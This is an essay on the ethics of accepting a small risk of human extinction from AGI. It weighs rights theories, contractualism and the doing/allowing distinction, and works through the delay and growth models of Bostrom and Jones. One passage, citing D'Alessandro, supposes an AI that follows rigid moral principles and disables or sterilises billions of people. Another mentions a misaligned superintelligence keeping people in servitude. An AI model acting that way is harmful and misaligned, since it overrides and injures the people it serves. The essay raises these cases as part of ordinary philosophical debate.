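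There cannot be a right against every risk, however small. Häggström himself would not object to a taxi manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing him, and he infers that the highest acceptable risk from AI must lie somewhere above that. D’Alessandro argues similarly in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that a machine programmed never to take any chance of causing serious harm could not act at all, because virtually everything it could do carries some chance of it.

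But the size of the risk can also be a strong reason against developing AGI. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, describes a Sunday drive that imposes a one in a million risk of death on Jones, who lives near the road. A 1% risk of extinction from AGI is ten thousand times larger, about the risk Jones would face from 192 years of weekly drives.

Road traffic as a whole would be a better example for Decker. By the World Health Organization's count, it kills about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly 1% of people over a seventy-year lifetime. Societies accept that risk, which is the same as in the 1% case. But it comes from more than a billion vehicles rather than any single motorist, and a country that finds it too high can lower its speed limits next year.

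The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks a risk to someone is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Most people endangered by traffic also benefit from it. Motorists endanger one another in roughly equal measure, and even people who never drive receive goods and ambulances by road. AGI is much less reciprocal, because a few thousand developers would endanger billions of people who pose no comparable risk to them. A fair share of the gains for everyone could make up for this, but the developers would have to secure it before they took the risk, because a promise to spread the benefits later gives a subsistence farmer little to rely on.

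Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, adds that the people who impose risks have rights too. They could hardly live if driving or cooking were banned. Developers barred from building AGI could still do almost anything else, so their own rights are a weak justification for endangering others. They would have a stronger argument if they appealed to the interests of the patients they hope to save.

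Another way to avoid paralysis is to recognise a right only against high risks. Judith Thomson, who did much to develop the modern theory of rights, considered this "High-Risk Thesis" but did not adopt it. McCarthy argues against it with the case of a man who wants to dispose of a dangerous chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour faces a one in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a one in a million risk. If the threshold for a right lies between these two risks, using the pond violates the neighbour's right and using the river violates nobody's, although the expected number of deaths is one for the river and a hundred-thousandth for the pond. McCarthy finds it more natural to say that each of the million has a small claim and that the claims add up, though he admits that philosophers don't understand this kind of addition well.

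Under the High-Risk Thesis, a developer who claimed a one in a million chance of extinction would, like the man at the river, infringe nobody's right, despite 8,200 expected deaths. The thesis would not help in the 1% case, because 1% is far above any threshold that would exempt only the risks of daily life.

McCarthy prefers to keep a right against all risks but to let benefits override it. In his example, you are away on holiday and I suddenly need a little of a drug you own to save my life. I may take it, but I owe you compensation afterwards, which suggests that I justifiably infringed your right. I may not take it merely for pleasure, or if you need it to stay alive. Following Thomson, McCarthy concludes that the greater the burden on the holder of a right, the more good it takes to justify infringing it. He measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so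 a tiny risk needs only a tiny justification, such as the pleasure of a Sunday drive.

By this measure, building AGI in the 1% case is like taking five months from the life of everyone who has forty years left. That is a serious imposition, but perhaps not an unthinkable one if each of them could expect to gain several years in return. Thomson also suggested that at least one person might have to gain more than any one right-holder loses. One patient whom AGI would save from certain death meets that condition. McCarthy leaves room for burdens so great that no benefit could justify them, and he counts exposing someone to high levels of radiation as normally one of these. The prohibition holds only if a 1% chance of death is also that great a burden, and he does not say whether it is.

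A right still matters in practice even if benefits can override it, because whoever wants to infringe it has to justify doing so. Häggström likewise says that developers should have to show, before releasing a model, that the risk is small. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) also puts the burden of proof on supporters of AGI, citing doubts about whether general intelligence helps a species survive in the long run, but it does not call for a ban.

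One of McCarthy's own examples is a problem for his scale. In it, the Sunday driver gets the same pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones, using a gun with a million chambers and one bullet. The risk and the benefit are the same as in the drive, yet many people who would forgive the drive would condemn the game. McCarthy thinks they are responding to the agent's intentions. AGI developers' intentions would be like those behind the drive, since they foresee a chance of killing people but do not aim at it.

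Martin Smith, in *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024), suggests considering how far a bad outcome would depart from the normal course of events, as well as how probable it is. A crash on a quiet road calls for an explanation, such as a burst tyre, but a shot in Russian roulette does not, because loaded guns are supposed to fire. Researchers disagree about which kind of risk AGI poses. Some expect a superintelligence to turn against people unless someone finds a way to prevent it, which would make extinction the normal result. Others think extinction would take a bizarre malfunction. Both groups could accept a 1% probability of extinction and still disagree about how much AGI resembles Russian roulette.

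### Justifying the risk to each person

Contractualism also takes each person's claim seriously. As Suikkanen explains, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon thought an action is right if we could justify it to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. Only individuals can object, and their objections cannot be added together. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, imagines a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. We should save Ann however many people would have headaches, because none of them has a complaint as strong as hers.

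Contractualists disagree about what counts as a person's complaint when nobody knows who will suffer. Rüger explains the dispute with an example from Johann Frick, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Effect | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves every child but paralyses one leg of each | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
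| 2 | Gives each child a separate 0.1% chance of dying and otherwise a full recovery | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| 3 | Saves 999,000 children completely but fails 1,000 whose names we know | Certain death | Death |

Frick judges complaints ex ante, by each child's prospects beforehand, and chooses Vaccine 2. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99 to each child on average. Every guardian who cared only about their own child would choose it. An ex post contractualist favours Vaccine 1, because among a million children somebody is practically certain to die from Vaccine 2, and that child will have a stronger complaint than anyone with a paralysed leg.

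Ex ante, whether a 1% risk of extinction is acceptable depends on what AGI would do for each person. Someone with forty years left loses about five months on average to the risk. If successful AGI would add more than that to their life, developing it improves their prospects, and a guardian who cared only about them would accept the risk. This reasoning doesn't involve weighing one person's loss against another's gain, so people who dislike expected-value calculations because they do have less reason to object.

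The ex ante view runs into trouble when people's prospects differ. In another of Frick's cases, we can either rescue Jones, a miner who will otherwise die underground, or spend the money on safety equipment that cuts the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of a hundred other miners. The equipment would be expected to save two lives, but Frick would rescue Jones because no other miner has as much at stake beforehand. By the same reasoning, one dying patient whom only AGI could cure would have a stronger claim than any of the 8.2 billion people facing a 1% risk. Frick concedes that his view "goes too far" when enough miners would die, as in a version with twenty expected deaths, and he then counts the total loss of life as well. A 1% risk to 8.2 billion people amounts to 82 million expected deaths.

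The ex post view might seem harsher on AGI, but here the shared risk helps the developer. The trouble with Vaccine 2 was that some child would almost certainly die, whereas AGI in the 1% case will probably kill nobody. Rüger thinks ex post contractualists should take account of how likely it is that anyone will end up with a complaint, and here the likelihood is 1%. If nobody builds AGI, on the other hand, it is practically certain that somebody will die of a disease it would have cured. So the ex post view also seems to favour building AGI, unless a person killed by AGI has a much stronger complaint than a patient whom nobody saved. (The toll from the previous section would fare worse, since it is sure to kill people.)

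Rüger's main objection to Frick also has less force in the 1% case. He imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in separate boxes, one of them made of weaker glass. You must let him either shoot at the weak box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, leaving each of those hostages slightly but permanently disfigured. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists will tell you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being the one who dies. Suppose disfigurement reduces the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, and death reduces it to 0. Shooting at the weak box then gives every hostage an average of 9.62, against 9.52 for the alternative. On the ex ante view, you should therefore sacrifice someone's life to spare others a minor injury, merely because nobody knows who that person is. AGI in the 1% case would kill either everyone or no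 one, so it would not single out an unlucky person in this way.

Curran argues in *Longtermism and aggregation* that people in the far future have only very weak individual claims under either form of contractualism. Someone who opposes AGI on contractualist grounds therefore cannot easily appeal to the enormous numbers of future lives in the previous section.

### Killing people and failing to save them

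If a patient whom nobody saved has as strong a complaint as a person killed by AGI, neither form of contractualism supports a prohibition. The prohibition therefore depends heavily on a distinction between doing harm and allowing it. In D'Alessandro's examples, which are the usual ones, it seems wrong to cut up one person and use the organs to save three others, but permissible to leave one person to drown in order to rescue three. One person dies and three survive in both cases, but the surgeon kills that person, while the rescuer only fails to save them.

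On this distinction, a developer who refuses to build AGI lets people die of diseases the developer did not cause, while one who builds it and causes human extinction has killed everyone. Blaming the AGI would be a poor excuse, just as blaming the dog is a poor excuse for an owner who leaves the gate open and lets a savage dog out.

The distinction between doing harm and failing to rescue is less clear when a government bans AGI, because the ban stops other people from rescuing patients, and blocking a rescue is closer to doing harm. Still, the police may stop an ambulance that is about to drive through a crowd. In McCarthy's theory, people may use proportionate force to prevent someone from wrongly imposing a risk, and governments that follow proper procedures may punish those who do so. A ban would then be legitimate if developing AGI wrongly imposed a risk.

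It also matters that the people AGI might kill are the same people it might save. D'Alessandro endorses the philosopher Charlotte Unruh's proposal that doing harm is no worse than allowing it when the behaviour, judged beforehand, does not increase anyone's risk of suffering harm. If this means each person's overall risk, and AGI would lower everyone's by preventing enough deaths from disease, the special objection to killing disappears. But the condition must hold for all 8.2 billion people, and some are surely young and healthy, or have no access to modern medicine and little prospect of getting it. If AGI would make these people less safe on balance, their objection stands.

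### The same principle applied to parents

A defender of the prohibition could resist this by claiming a very strong asymmetry between harms and benefits. D'Alessandro warns that a strong asymmetry can also condemn having children. Every child will experience some pain. If causing pain is a harm, and only a dramatically greater benefit can justify a harm, then having a child is wrong unless the good in that child's life is expected to be dramatically greater than the bad. A life could be well worth living and still fail this test. The philosopher David Benatar, who goes further and thinks that most lives are very bad, concludes that it would be better if humans became extinct, preferably soon, though he wants this to happen because people stop having children, not because they are killed. It is awkward for an argument against risking extinction to lead towards this conclusion.

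*The paralysis argument* (Mogensen and MacAskill, 2021) extends the problem to almost everything people do. Small acts, such as delaying someone at a traffic light, change when couples conceive and therefore which children are born. Those children and their descendants will suffer and cause harms that would not otherwise have happened. If doing harm is much worse than allowing it, we should do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill consider this conclusion absurd and present it as a problem for moral asymmetries such as the one between doing and allowing harm.

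D'Alessandro mainly worries about AI systems that follow such principles more consistently than people do. A system that expected humans to make it help create 10²³ new beings might disable or sterilise ten billion people first.

A defender of the prohibition can reasonably reply that parents who create a child take nothing from anyone who already exists, while AGI endangers existing people. But parents also expose their existing children to a small chance of death for the children's own good, by driving them to school or agreeing to operations on them, and hardly anyone objects. So a benefit to someone can sometimes justify exposing them to a risk they never accepted, at least when somebody with the authority to decide has accepted it for them. Whether anyone has that authority over humanity is a separate question.

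### How many rescues could justify a killing

Deontologists think that some acts are wrong even when they have the best consequences. Strict deontologists, such as Immanuel Kant, hold that murder is wrong whatever it would prevent. They need to say how probable a death must be before risking it resembles murder, and D'Alessandro notes that any cut-off will be arbitrary. A cut-off also doesn't help them choose between options that all exceed it, even if one would kill a thousand people and another would kill everyone.

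Many contemporary deontologists are more moderate. They give causing harm more weight than preventing it, so that it is wrong to kill one person to save one other but may be acceptable to kill one to save a million. Threshold deontologists instead keep the prohibition until obeying it would be disastrous enough, then judge by the consequences alone. If they thought the deaths from disease were disastrous enough, they could accept the 1% case as soon as the expected lives saved outnumbered the expected lives lost. But large stakes can override other rights too, so the danger of extinction might justify restrictions on AI developers, such as searches of their laboratories, that would be outrageous in any other industry.

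For the moderates, the answer depends on how much worse it is to kill someone than to fail to save them. The 1% case carries 82 million expected deaths. If killing and failing to save are equally bad, AGI would have to save about 83 million people when it succeeds, slightly more than 82 million because it succeeds only 99% of the time. If killing is ten times as bad, it would have to save about 830 million, and if fifty times as bad, about 4.1 billion. Unruh's proposal would remove the extra weight on killing if AGI left nobody more likely to suffer harm overall. Otherwise, if only the lives of people now alive count, anyone who would refuse to kill one person to save a hundred must also refuse the 1% case, even if a successful AGI would save everyone now alive.

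## Weighing the risk against deaths from ageing, disease and poverty

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. If AGI led to a superintelligence that could cure both, most people now alive might avoid the deaths they can otherwise expect within a few decades. Refusing to build it would then also result in deaths, perhaps more than the 82 million expected from a 1% risk of extinction.

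*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the fullest version of this argument. It surprised many readers because Bostrom's earlier work had done much to make extinction from AI a respectable worry. In reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom argues that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He compares developing AGI to surgery on a patient with advanced heart disease. Without the operation, the patient might live for several more months, with a growing danger of a fatal attack. The operation could kill the patient, but it brings many healthy years if it works. Opponents of AGI often compare it instead to Russian roulette, in which the player has nothing to gain.

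The comparison makes developing AGI look better than it should, because the heart patient has months to live, while the average person in Bostrom's calculations has forty years left. A healthy thirty-year-old considering a dangerous operation to prevent a heart attack at seventy would ask whether it could wait until surgeons had improved. Bostrom spends most of the paper on that question, but he starts with a simpler choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it.

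### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view and counts only people who already exist. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Someone who faced that risk every year would live for about 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

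(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general formula also allows for life getting better. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly chance of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. At a constant yearly risk *m*, people live 1/*m* years on average. Life without superintelligence is therefore worth *q*₀/*m*₀, and life after a successful launch is worth *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is the better bet when

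*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

If life after the launch were twice as good, the cut-off would rise from 97.1% to 98.6%. If superintelligence only raised the number of years people could expect to live from 40 to 60, the cut-off would be one third, or two thirds if those 60 years were also twice as good.

A 1% risk of extinction easily passes this test. Any medical advance that added more than five months to the average life would make up for it. With Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years, life expectancy rises to 1,386 years after accounting for the risk. The result would hold even if nearly all of the promised life extension never happened.

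The *x* in this formula is the probability of extinction or, more generally, the expected fraction of people killed by the launch. It does not cover disempowerment. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave many people alive, so the tolerable probability of *misalignment* could be higher than 97%. But some of the survivors might be worse off than the dead. Critics of the paper worried that a few people, or the AI itself, might keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. If the 1% case also included some chance of 1,400 years of misery, with each year as bad as an ordinary year is good, that chance would have to reach 48% before launching lowered expected welfare. If each year were a hundred times as bad as that, a chance of just under 1% would be enough.

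### What a delay costs

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. At that rate, ordinary causes kill 82 million people, the expected death toll from a 1% risk of extinction, in 482 days, or about sixteen months. If AGI would end all ordinary deaths on the day it arrived, a sixteen-month pause that completely removed the 1% risk would break even, and a longer pause would lead to more deaths than it prevented.

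By the same arithmetic, lowering extinction risk by a tenth of a percentage point justifies a delay of up to 48 days. A company that could lower the risk from 1% to 0.9% with a month of extra testing should do the testing, even on the most generous assumption about what AGI could cure.

That assumption is very generous, and the break-even delay gets longer as AGI prevents fewer deaths:

| Share of ordinary deaths AGI would prevent | Delay that costs 82 million lives |
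|---|---|
| All | 16 months |
| Half | 2 years 8 months |
| A quarter | 5 years 3 months |
| A tenth | 13 years |

Counting years of life lost instead of deaths also strengthens the case for waiting, unless AGI stops ageing. Extinction would take about forty years from the average person. Most people who die of disease are old, and curing one disease would often leave them to die of another. If each prevented death gave someone ten more years on average, AGI would have to prevent every ordinary death for more than five years to make up for the 3.3 billion expected years of life lost from a 1% risk of extinction. If AGI could fully rejuvenate people, each person saved would gain centuries, and the comparison would again favour haste.

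Suppose that AGI's cures took twenty years to reach everyone. Delaying AGI by a year would still lead to about 62 million more deaths in the end, because every stage of the rollout would come a year late, but most of those deaths would occur many years from now. A slow rollout would also lengthen the time before the lives AGI saved offset the risk. If AGI prevented a steadily rising share of ordinary deaths, reaching all of them after twenty years, it would take more than seven years to save 82 million people. In that time, ordinary medicine might find some of the same cures, and the lives they saved could no longer be credited to AGI.

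### How long to wait for a safer launch

The sixteen-month figure assumes that the pause removes the whole risk. More realistically, safety research would reduce it gradually, so Bostrom works out the best launch date for different starting risks and rates of progress. Waiting a little longer at risk *p* lowers the probability of extinction by *rp* a year, where *r* is the rate of safety progress. It also means that people die at the old rate *m*₀, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded. The cost of waiting is therefore *m*₀(1 − *p*), minus *m*₁ to credit the ordinary life that people enjoy in the meantime. Setting the cost equal to the benefit gives the risk at which to launch:

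*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

If safety work cuts the risk of extinction by 10% a year, the best time to launch AGI is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, however high it started. If the risk is already below that threshold, the best time is now. Faster progress on safety lowers the threshold, to about 3% if researchers can halve the risk every year.

An early launch is best when safety research progresses either very slowly or very quickly. If the starting risk is 50% and research cuts it by 1% a year, the best delay is zero, because people would die during the wait for very little reduction in risk. The best delay is 9.4 years if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, 3.9 years at 50%, and 1.7 years at 90%. It shortens at the higher rates because the research is finished sooner.

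Bostrom then adds three complications. He discounts the future by 3% a year, which makes a life of many centuries worth much less today. He assumes life after the launch is twice as good. Finally, he allows for diminishing returns, so that ten extra years matter more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 years than to someone who would live for 1,390. The parameter γ measures how quickly the value of extra years falls. At γ = 0 every year counts equally, and Bostrom uses 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. The delays below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and are calculated on the assumption that safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year. The break-even risks follow from the paper's formulas and apply to a choice between launching now and never launching.

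| Assumptions, each added to those above | Break-even risk | Best delay at 1% risk | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discounting | 44% | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good | 72% | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing returns | 61% | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

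Discounting alone more than halves the 97% figure, so it is a poor guide to what someone with ordinary impatience should accept. The estimate of γ is also unreliable here, because it comes from choices about lives of ordinary length and Bostrom applies it to lives of many centuries. But none of these changes comes close to reversing the conclusion about a 1% risk. In the simplest model, waiting helps at that level of risk only if safety work would cut the risk by more than about 91% a year.

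That last figure is too high, because the model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. Bostrom gives everyone a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, so that they have an average of 40 years left. Among 8.2 billion people, this means 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. The error matters less for a wait of several decades, because real mortality will rise as the present population ages. With the real death rate, a short wait in the 1% case becomes worthwhile once safety work can cut the risk by about half in a year, which is still a lot to ask of researchers but no longer absurd.

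The timing of a delay also matters. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the actual system and use it in their work. He therefore recommends moving quickly until then and pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years. Developers could test the system during the pause and wait longer if it failed, but the tests he models can only expose a very dangerous system, and cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

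He does not conclude that governments should order such a pause. A badly designed one might drive the work into secret or military projects, or never end. For people alive now, a permanent ban is almost as bad in his model as extinction, because it leaves them with 40 years to live instead of 1,400, while extinction leaves them with none. A pause that removed a 1% risk of extinction but had a 1% chance of becoming permanent would therefore gain them almost nothing. Someone who cares about future generations would consider extinction far worse than a permanent ban, because people who never build AGI can still have descendants.

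Waiting would become much more attractive if scientists found a treatment for ageing without AGI. Bostrom considers a treatment that arrives within five years and cuts age-related decline by 90%. People could then wait fifty years for a safer AGI and face less danger from ordinary causes than they now face in ten. Several critics complained that he models safety progress in detail but never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile, but noted that progress has been slow. Without an estimate, the short delays in his main tables are best read as applying only if progress stays slow.

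### Deaths from poverty

Poverty needs separate treatment because people already know how to prevent many of the deaths it causes. Death certificates don't list poverty as a cause, so child deaths serve as a rough guide to the scale, though they leave out adults. United Nations agencies estimate that a little under five million children die before their fifth birthday each year, mostly from infections, complications of birth and other causes that rarely kill children in rich countries.

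If AGI saved five million children a year and did nothing else, it would need about sixteen years to save 82 million lives. Counting years of life instead, with a young child gaining perhaps 65 years, it would still need about ten years to make up for the expected loss. Denkenberger's suggestion that AGI could save billions of people even if it only ended poverty looks too optimistic. At five million a year, saving the first billion would take two centuries. Counting adults saved would shorten that time, but there would have to be very many of them to bring it within the lifetimes of people alive today.

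AGI should also be credited only with preventing deaths that nothing else would have prevented. More than twelve million children under five died in 1990. Vaccines, mosquito nets, rehydration salts, cleaner water and rising incomes have since cut the annual number by more than half without putting humanity at risk. If such measures would prevent half of the remaining child deaths anyway, the sixteen years become about thirty-three.

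If someone says this problem is already solved, a supporter of AGI can fairly reply that people have known how to save these children for decades and have not done it. But the obstacle is mostly a lack of money and political will. AGI might supply the money through faster growth, though somebody would still have to decide to spend it on the poor. The argument from ageing does not have this weakness, because no amount of money can currently buy a cure.

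### Who would live longer

Bostrom points out that the best launch date differs from person to person. An 85-year-old may not survive a ten-year wait for a safer system, while a 20-year-old probably will. People with miserable lives also have less to lose and more to gain. He therefore thinks a prioritarian view, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, favours launching AGI sooner. According to Bostrom, the younger populations of poor countries are not a reason to wait, because people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. The difference in life expectancy is larger than the difference in age.

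This argument requires the poor to share in the benefits, and the models assume that everyone does. If only one person in ten received the new treatments, average life expectancy in the 1% case would still rise from 40 years to about 174. But that average would combine 1,386 years for the people treated with a loss of about five months for everyone else. A prioritarian should be especially reluctant to approve of that, and might insist on a credible plan for sharing the treatments before approving the launch.

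Some people also doubt that an extra thousand years would do anyone much good. Bostrom discusses a "full cup" view, on which dying before about seventy is bad but living beyond that age is not much better. He thinks people find this plausible because old age currently brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could remove. He also cites a study which suggests that hospital patients aged 80 and over still value their remaining time. More than two thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

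Even the full cup view need not rule out a 1% risk. Suppose a 20-year-old has a one in five chance of dying before seventy, and would lose twenty years on average by doing so. That person can expect to live 46 more years before seventy. If AGI prevented all early deaths but carried a 1% risk of extinction, the figure would rise to 49.5. At a 10% risk it would fall to 45, and the young would do better without AGI. The full cup view is one of the few assumptions about the value of a long life that make a 10% risk look clearly worse than a 1% risk.

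### What people want besides a longer life

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper treats people as if they cared almost entirely about their own future welfare. Ask an ordinary person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he expects neither 95% nor 20% nor even 1%, but bewilderment at the question. A defender of the calculation could say that such people are confused about what they really want. Häggström calls this paternalism, and he does not favour the kind that gives people long lives at a 95% risk of killing them all. (He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, which is a separate issue.)

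Decker expects the opposite answer. He believes everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, since people risk death every day for lesser pleasures. Neither he nor Häggström cites a survey. One critic of Bostrom's paper noted that societies make almost no effort to extend life radically, which suggests that few people want it very much. But people may make little effort because they think it is impossible, and a working treatment could quickly change their minds.

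Bostrom considers people's concern for their families. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. Häggström replies that he also cares about generations not yet born, whom Bostrom's paper leaves out. A person-affecting view gives those generations no weight of their own, but it can still count living people's wish for humanity to continue.

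A little concern for future generations changes the results considerably. Another critic suggested assuming that people would sacrifice 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. In Bostrom's simplest model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch date for purely selfish people is about nine years away, when the risk is still 32%. People willing to make the 10% sacrifice would wait about 22 years, by which time the risk would be 16%. If the risk starts at 1% and falls by 10% a year, the same sacrifice would turn an immediate launch into a wait of four and a half years and lower the risk to about 0.6%.

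People who give future lives full weight would wait much longer. Bostrom acknowledges that his 2003 work showed that very long delays can be best on an impersonal view if they reduce the risk. He had planned to include an impersonal analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* but left it for later, and he admits in a note at the start that it "might never get done". Häggström finds this infuriating. He fears that policymakers will take the calculations literally while Bostrom remains free to say that they were never his recommendations.

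Bostrom told his critics that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one part of a more complicated morality, worth examining separately before combining it with the others. This is a normal way to do philosophy, and the paper's subtitle says it concerns existing people. But if someone gives even a little weight to 10¹⁶ possible future lives, those lives will dominate the combined result. Such a reader can use the paper to estimate how much people alive today would lose by waiting, but not to decide whether to wait.

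### Killing most people to extend a few lives

Bostrom's simple model defines the risk as the expected fraction of people killed. A critic on the forum where he posted the paper pointed out that the model therefore gives the same value to a 97% chance of killing everyone and to a procedure that is certain to kill 97% of humanity but lets the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the procedure monstrous. The critic argued that the gamble is even worse, because the 3% could at least have children and rebuild, so anyone who rejects the procedure and cares at all about the future should reject the gamble too.

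Bostrom replied that the simple model was not meant to show that a 97% risk is "acceptable", although his paper uses that word in the heading of the table that gives the figure. Under the model's assumptions, launching raises life expectancy only if the risk is below 97%, and he built the later models because the simple one omits so much. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, even if both have the same expected results. Random killing would also leave people with extremely unequal lives, which some egalitarians would object to even if everyone had started with the same chance.

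Despite that heading, the reply about 97% is fair, and it answers the crudest summaries of the paper. (The introduction to an interview, *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, makes the opposite mistake by saying he would accept a "small chance" of annihilation, when launching is the best choice in some of his models at a risk of 30% or more.) But the critic's argument also works with lower numbers. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, selfish people would launch once it reached 32%. The equivalent procedure would kill almost a third of humanity to give everyone else a very long life, and few people would approve of that either.

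At a 1% risk, the procedure is the toll described earlier, in which AGI is certain to kill one person in a hundred. Each survivor would gain more than a thousand years of life. Some people who reject the 97% procedure would hesitate to reject this one, as they might with a vaccine that killed one recipient in a hundred and protected the rest from a disease that was certain to kill them. The critic has therefore shown that life expectancy cannot be the only thing that matters at high risks, but the argument has much less force at 1% for anyone who would accept the vaccine.

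### Extinction as deaths that were coming anyway

Decker goes further than Bostrom. He argues that we are all going to die anyway, so extinction merely rearranges those deaths. He accepts that some safety work is worthwhile even for selfish reasons. But if the only choice is between stopping AI entirely and developing AGI at a substantial risk of extinction, he would take the risk. He thinks death doesn't matter at all to the dead, because it ends experience. He also doesn't worry about the people who would have been born later, because small events change who is born, so there is no definite group to whom anyone could offer the deal.

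The claim about rearranging deaths would also excuse murder, since every murder only brings forward a death that was coming anyway. Murder is still terrible because of the years it takes away. A commenter under Decker's essay similarly argued that if only people now alive matter, the timing of their deaths matters a great deal, and having them all die at once would be a major change.

Decker's view of death also weakens his own case for AGI. If being dead is no loss to the dead, it is hard to see why preventing death would justify a substantial risk. He could answer that continued life is good because of the experiences it contains, and that AGI would be valuable because it would add centuries of them. But by the same reasoning early death is bad, and extinction would deprive the average person now alive of about forty years of experiences. Decker would then have to weigh that loss against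 the gain, which returns him to Bostrom's question of how large the risk is and how many years success would add.

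## Weighing the risk against economic growth

AGI might make people richer as well as longer-lived. If machines could do most research, progress would no longer depend on the number of human researchers, and economies might grow several times faster than they do now. The 33% chance of doom that Denkenberger mentioned on the forum comes from *The A.I. Dilemma*, in which Jones calculates how much extinction risk such growth might be worth. His arithmetic is sound, but the result depends heavily on his assumptions. Changing one of them lowers the 33% to 4%, and changing another lowers it to zero.

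### Where the 33% comes from

Jones imagines a planner who decides for everyone how many years, *T*, to run a powerful AI. Each year raises consumption per person by a rate *g* and has a probability δ of killing everyone. After *T* years, consumption has risen from *c*₀ to *c*₀ exp(*gT*), and humanity has survived with probability exp(−δ*T*). Survivors then keep that level of consumption for ever. If *u*(*c*) is the value, or utility, of a year lived at consumption *c*, and being dead is worth zero, the planner picks the *T* that maximises

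exp(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*₀ exp(*gT*)).

The planner finds the best *T* by asking whether one more year is worth the risk. That year raises consumption by a fraction *g*, but with probability δ it kills everyone. To compare the two, Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption, *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*)/(*u*′(*c*)*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the marginal utility of consumption. The planner should continue while δ × *v*(*c*) is less than *g*, and stop when *v*(*c*) = *g*/δ.

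American policymakers typically value a life at around $10 million. For someone with forty years left, that is $250,000 a year, about six times average yearly consumption of $40,000, so *v* starts at 6.

Now suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. With *v* at 6, the expected loss in the first year is 1% of 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. The gain is 10%, so the planner goes ahead. As people get richer, each year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and the planner stops once *v* reaches 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

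How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. Under logarithmic utility, *v* rises by one whenever consumption multiplies by about 2.7, so people must become 55 times richer for *v* to rise from 6 to 10. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and a 1% yearly risk over that time adds up to a 33% chance of extinction.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead, the first year costs 12% of consumption and still adds only 10%, so the planner never starts. The accepted risk falls from one in three to zero. Jones calls both risk rates "completely made up", and both are within his range of uncertainty.

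Under the same formulas, a lower yearly risk leads the planner to accept a higher total risk, because the planner uses the safer AI for longer. At 0.5% a year, the planner runs the AI for 140 years, by which time the total risk has reached 50%. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total approaches 63%. The 33% is therefore the risk that has built up by the time more growth stops being worth it, not a limit on acceptable risk. If the planner could get the whole 55-fold increase from a single gamble, the highest tolerable risk would be 40%.

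In this model, a one-time 1% risk of extinction is worth taking if success would permanently make everyone 6% to 7% richer than if incomes stayed at today's level. Incomes in rich countries usually grow that much in three or four years. Many people will think 82 million expected deaths is a lot to accept for three or four years of growth, and some possible reasons are given below.

### How quickly money loses its value

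The parameter γ, the curvature of utility, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. When γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling. For example, if γ = 2 and today's average American has a utility of 6, the ceiling is 7. Doubling consumption raises utility to 6.5, and doubling it again raises it to 6.75.

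When extra money adds so little, the planner has less reason to risk what people already have. With a 1% yearly risk and γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total extinction risk is 4%. With γ = 3, the planner stops after about two and a half years, when the total risk is 2%.

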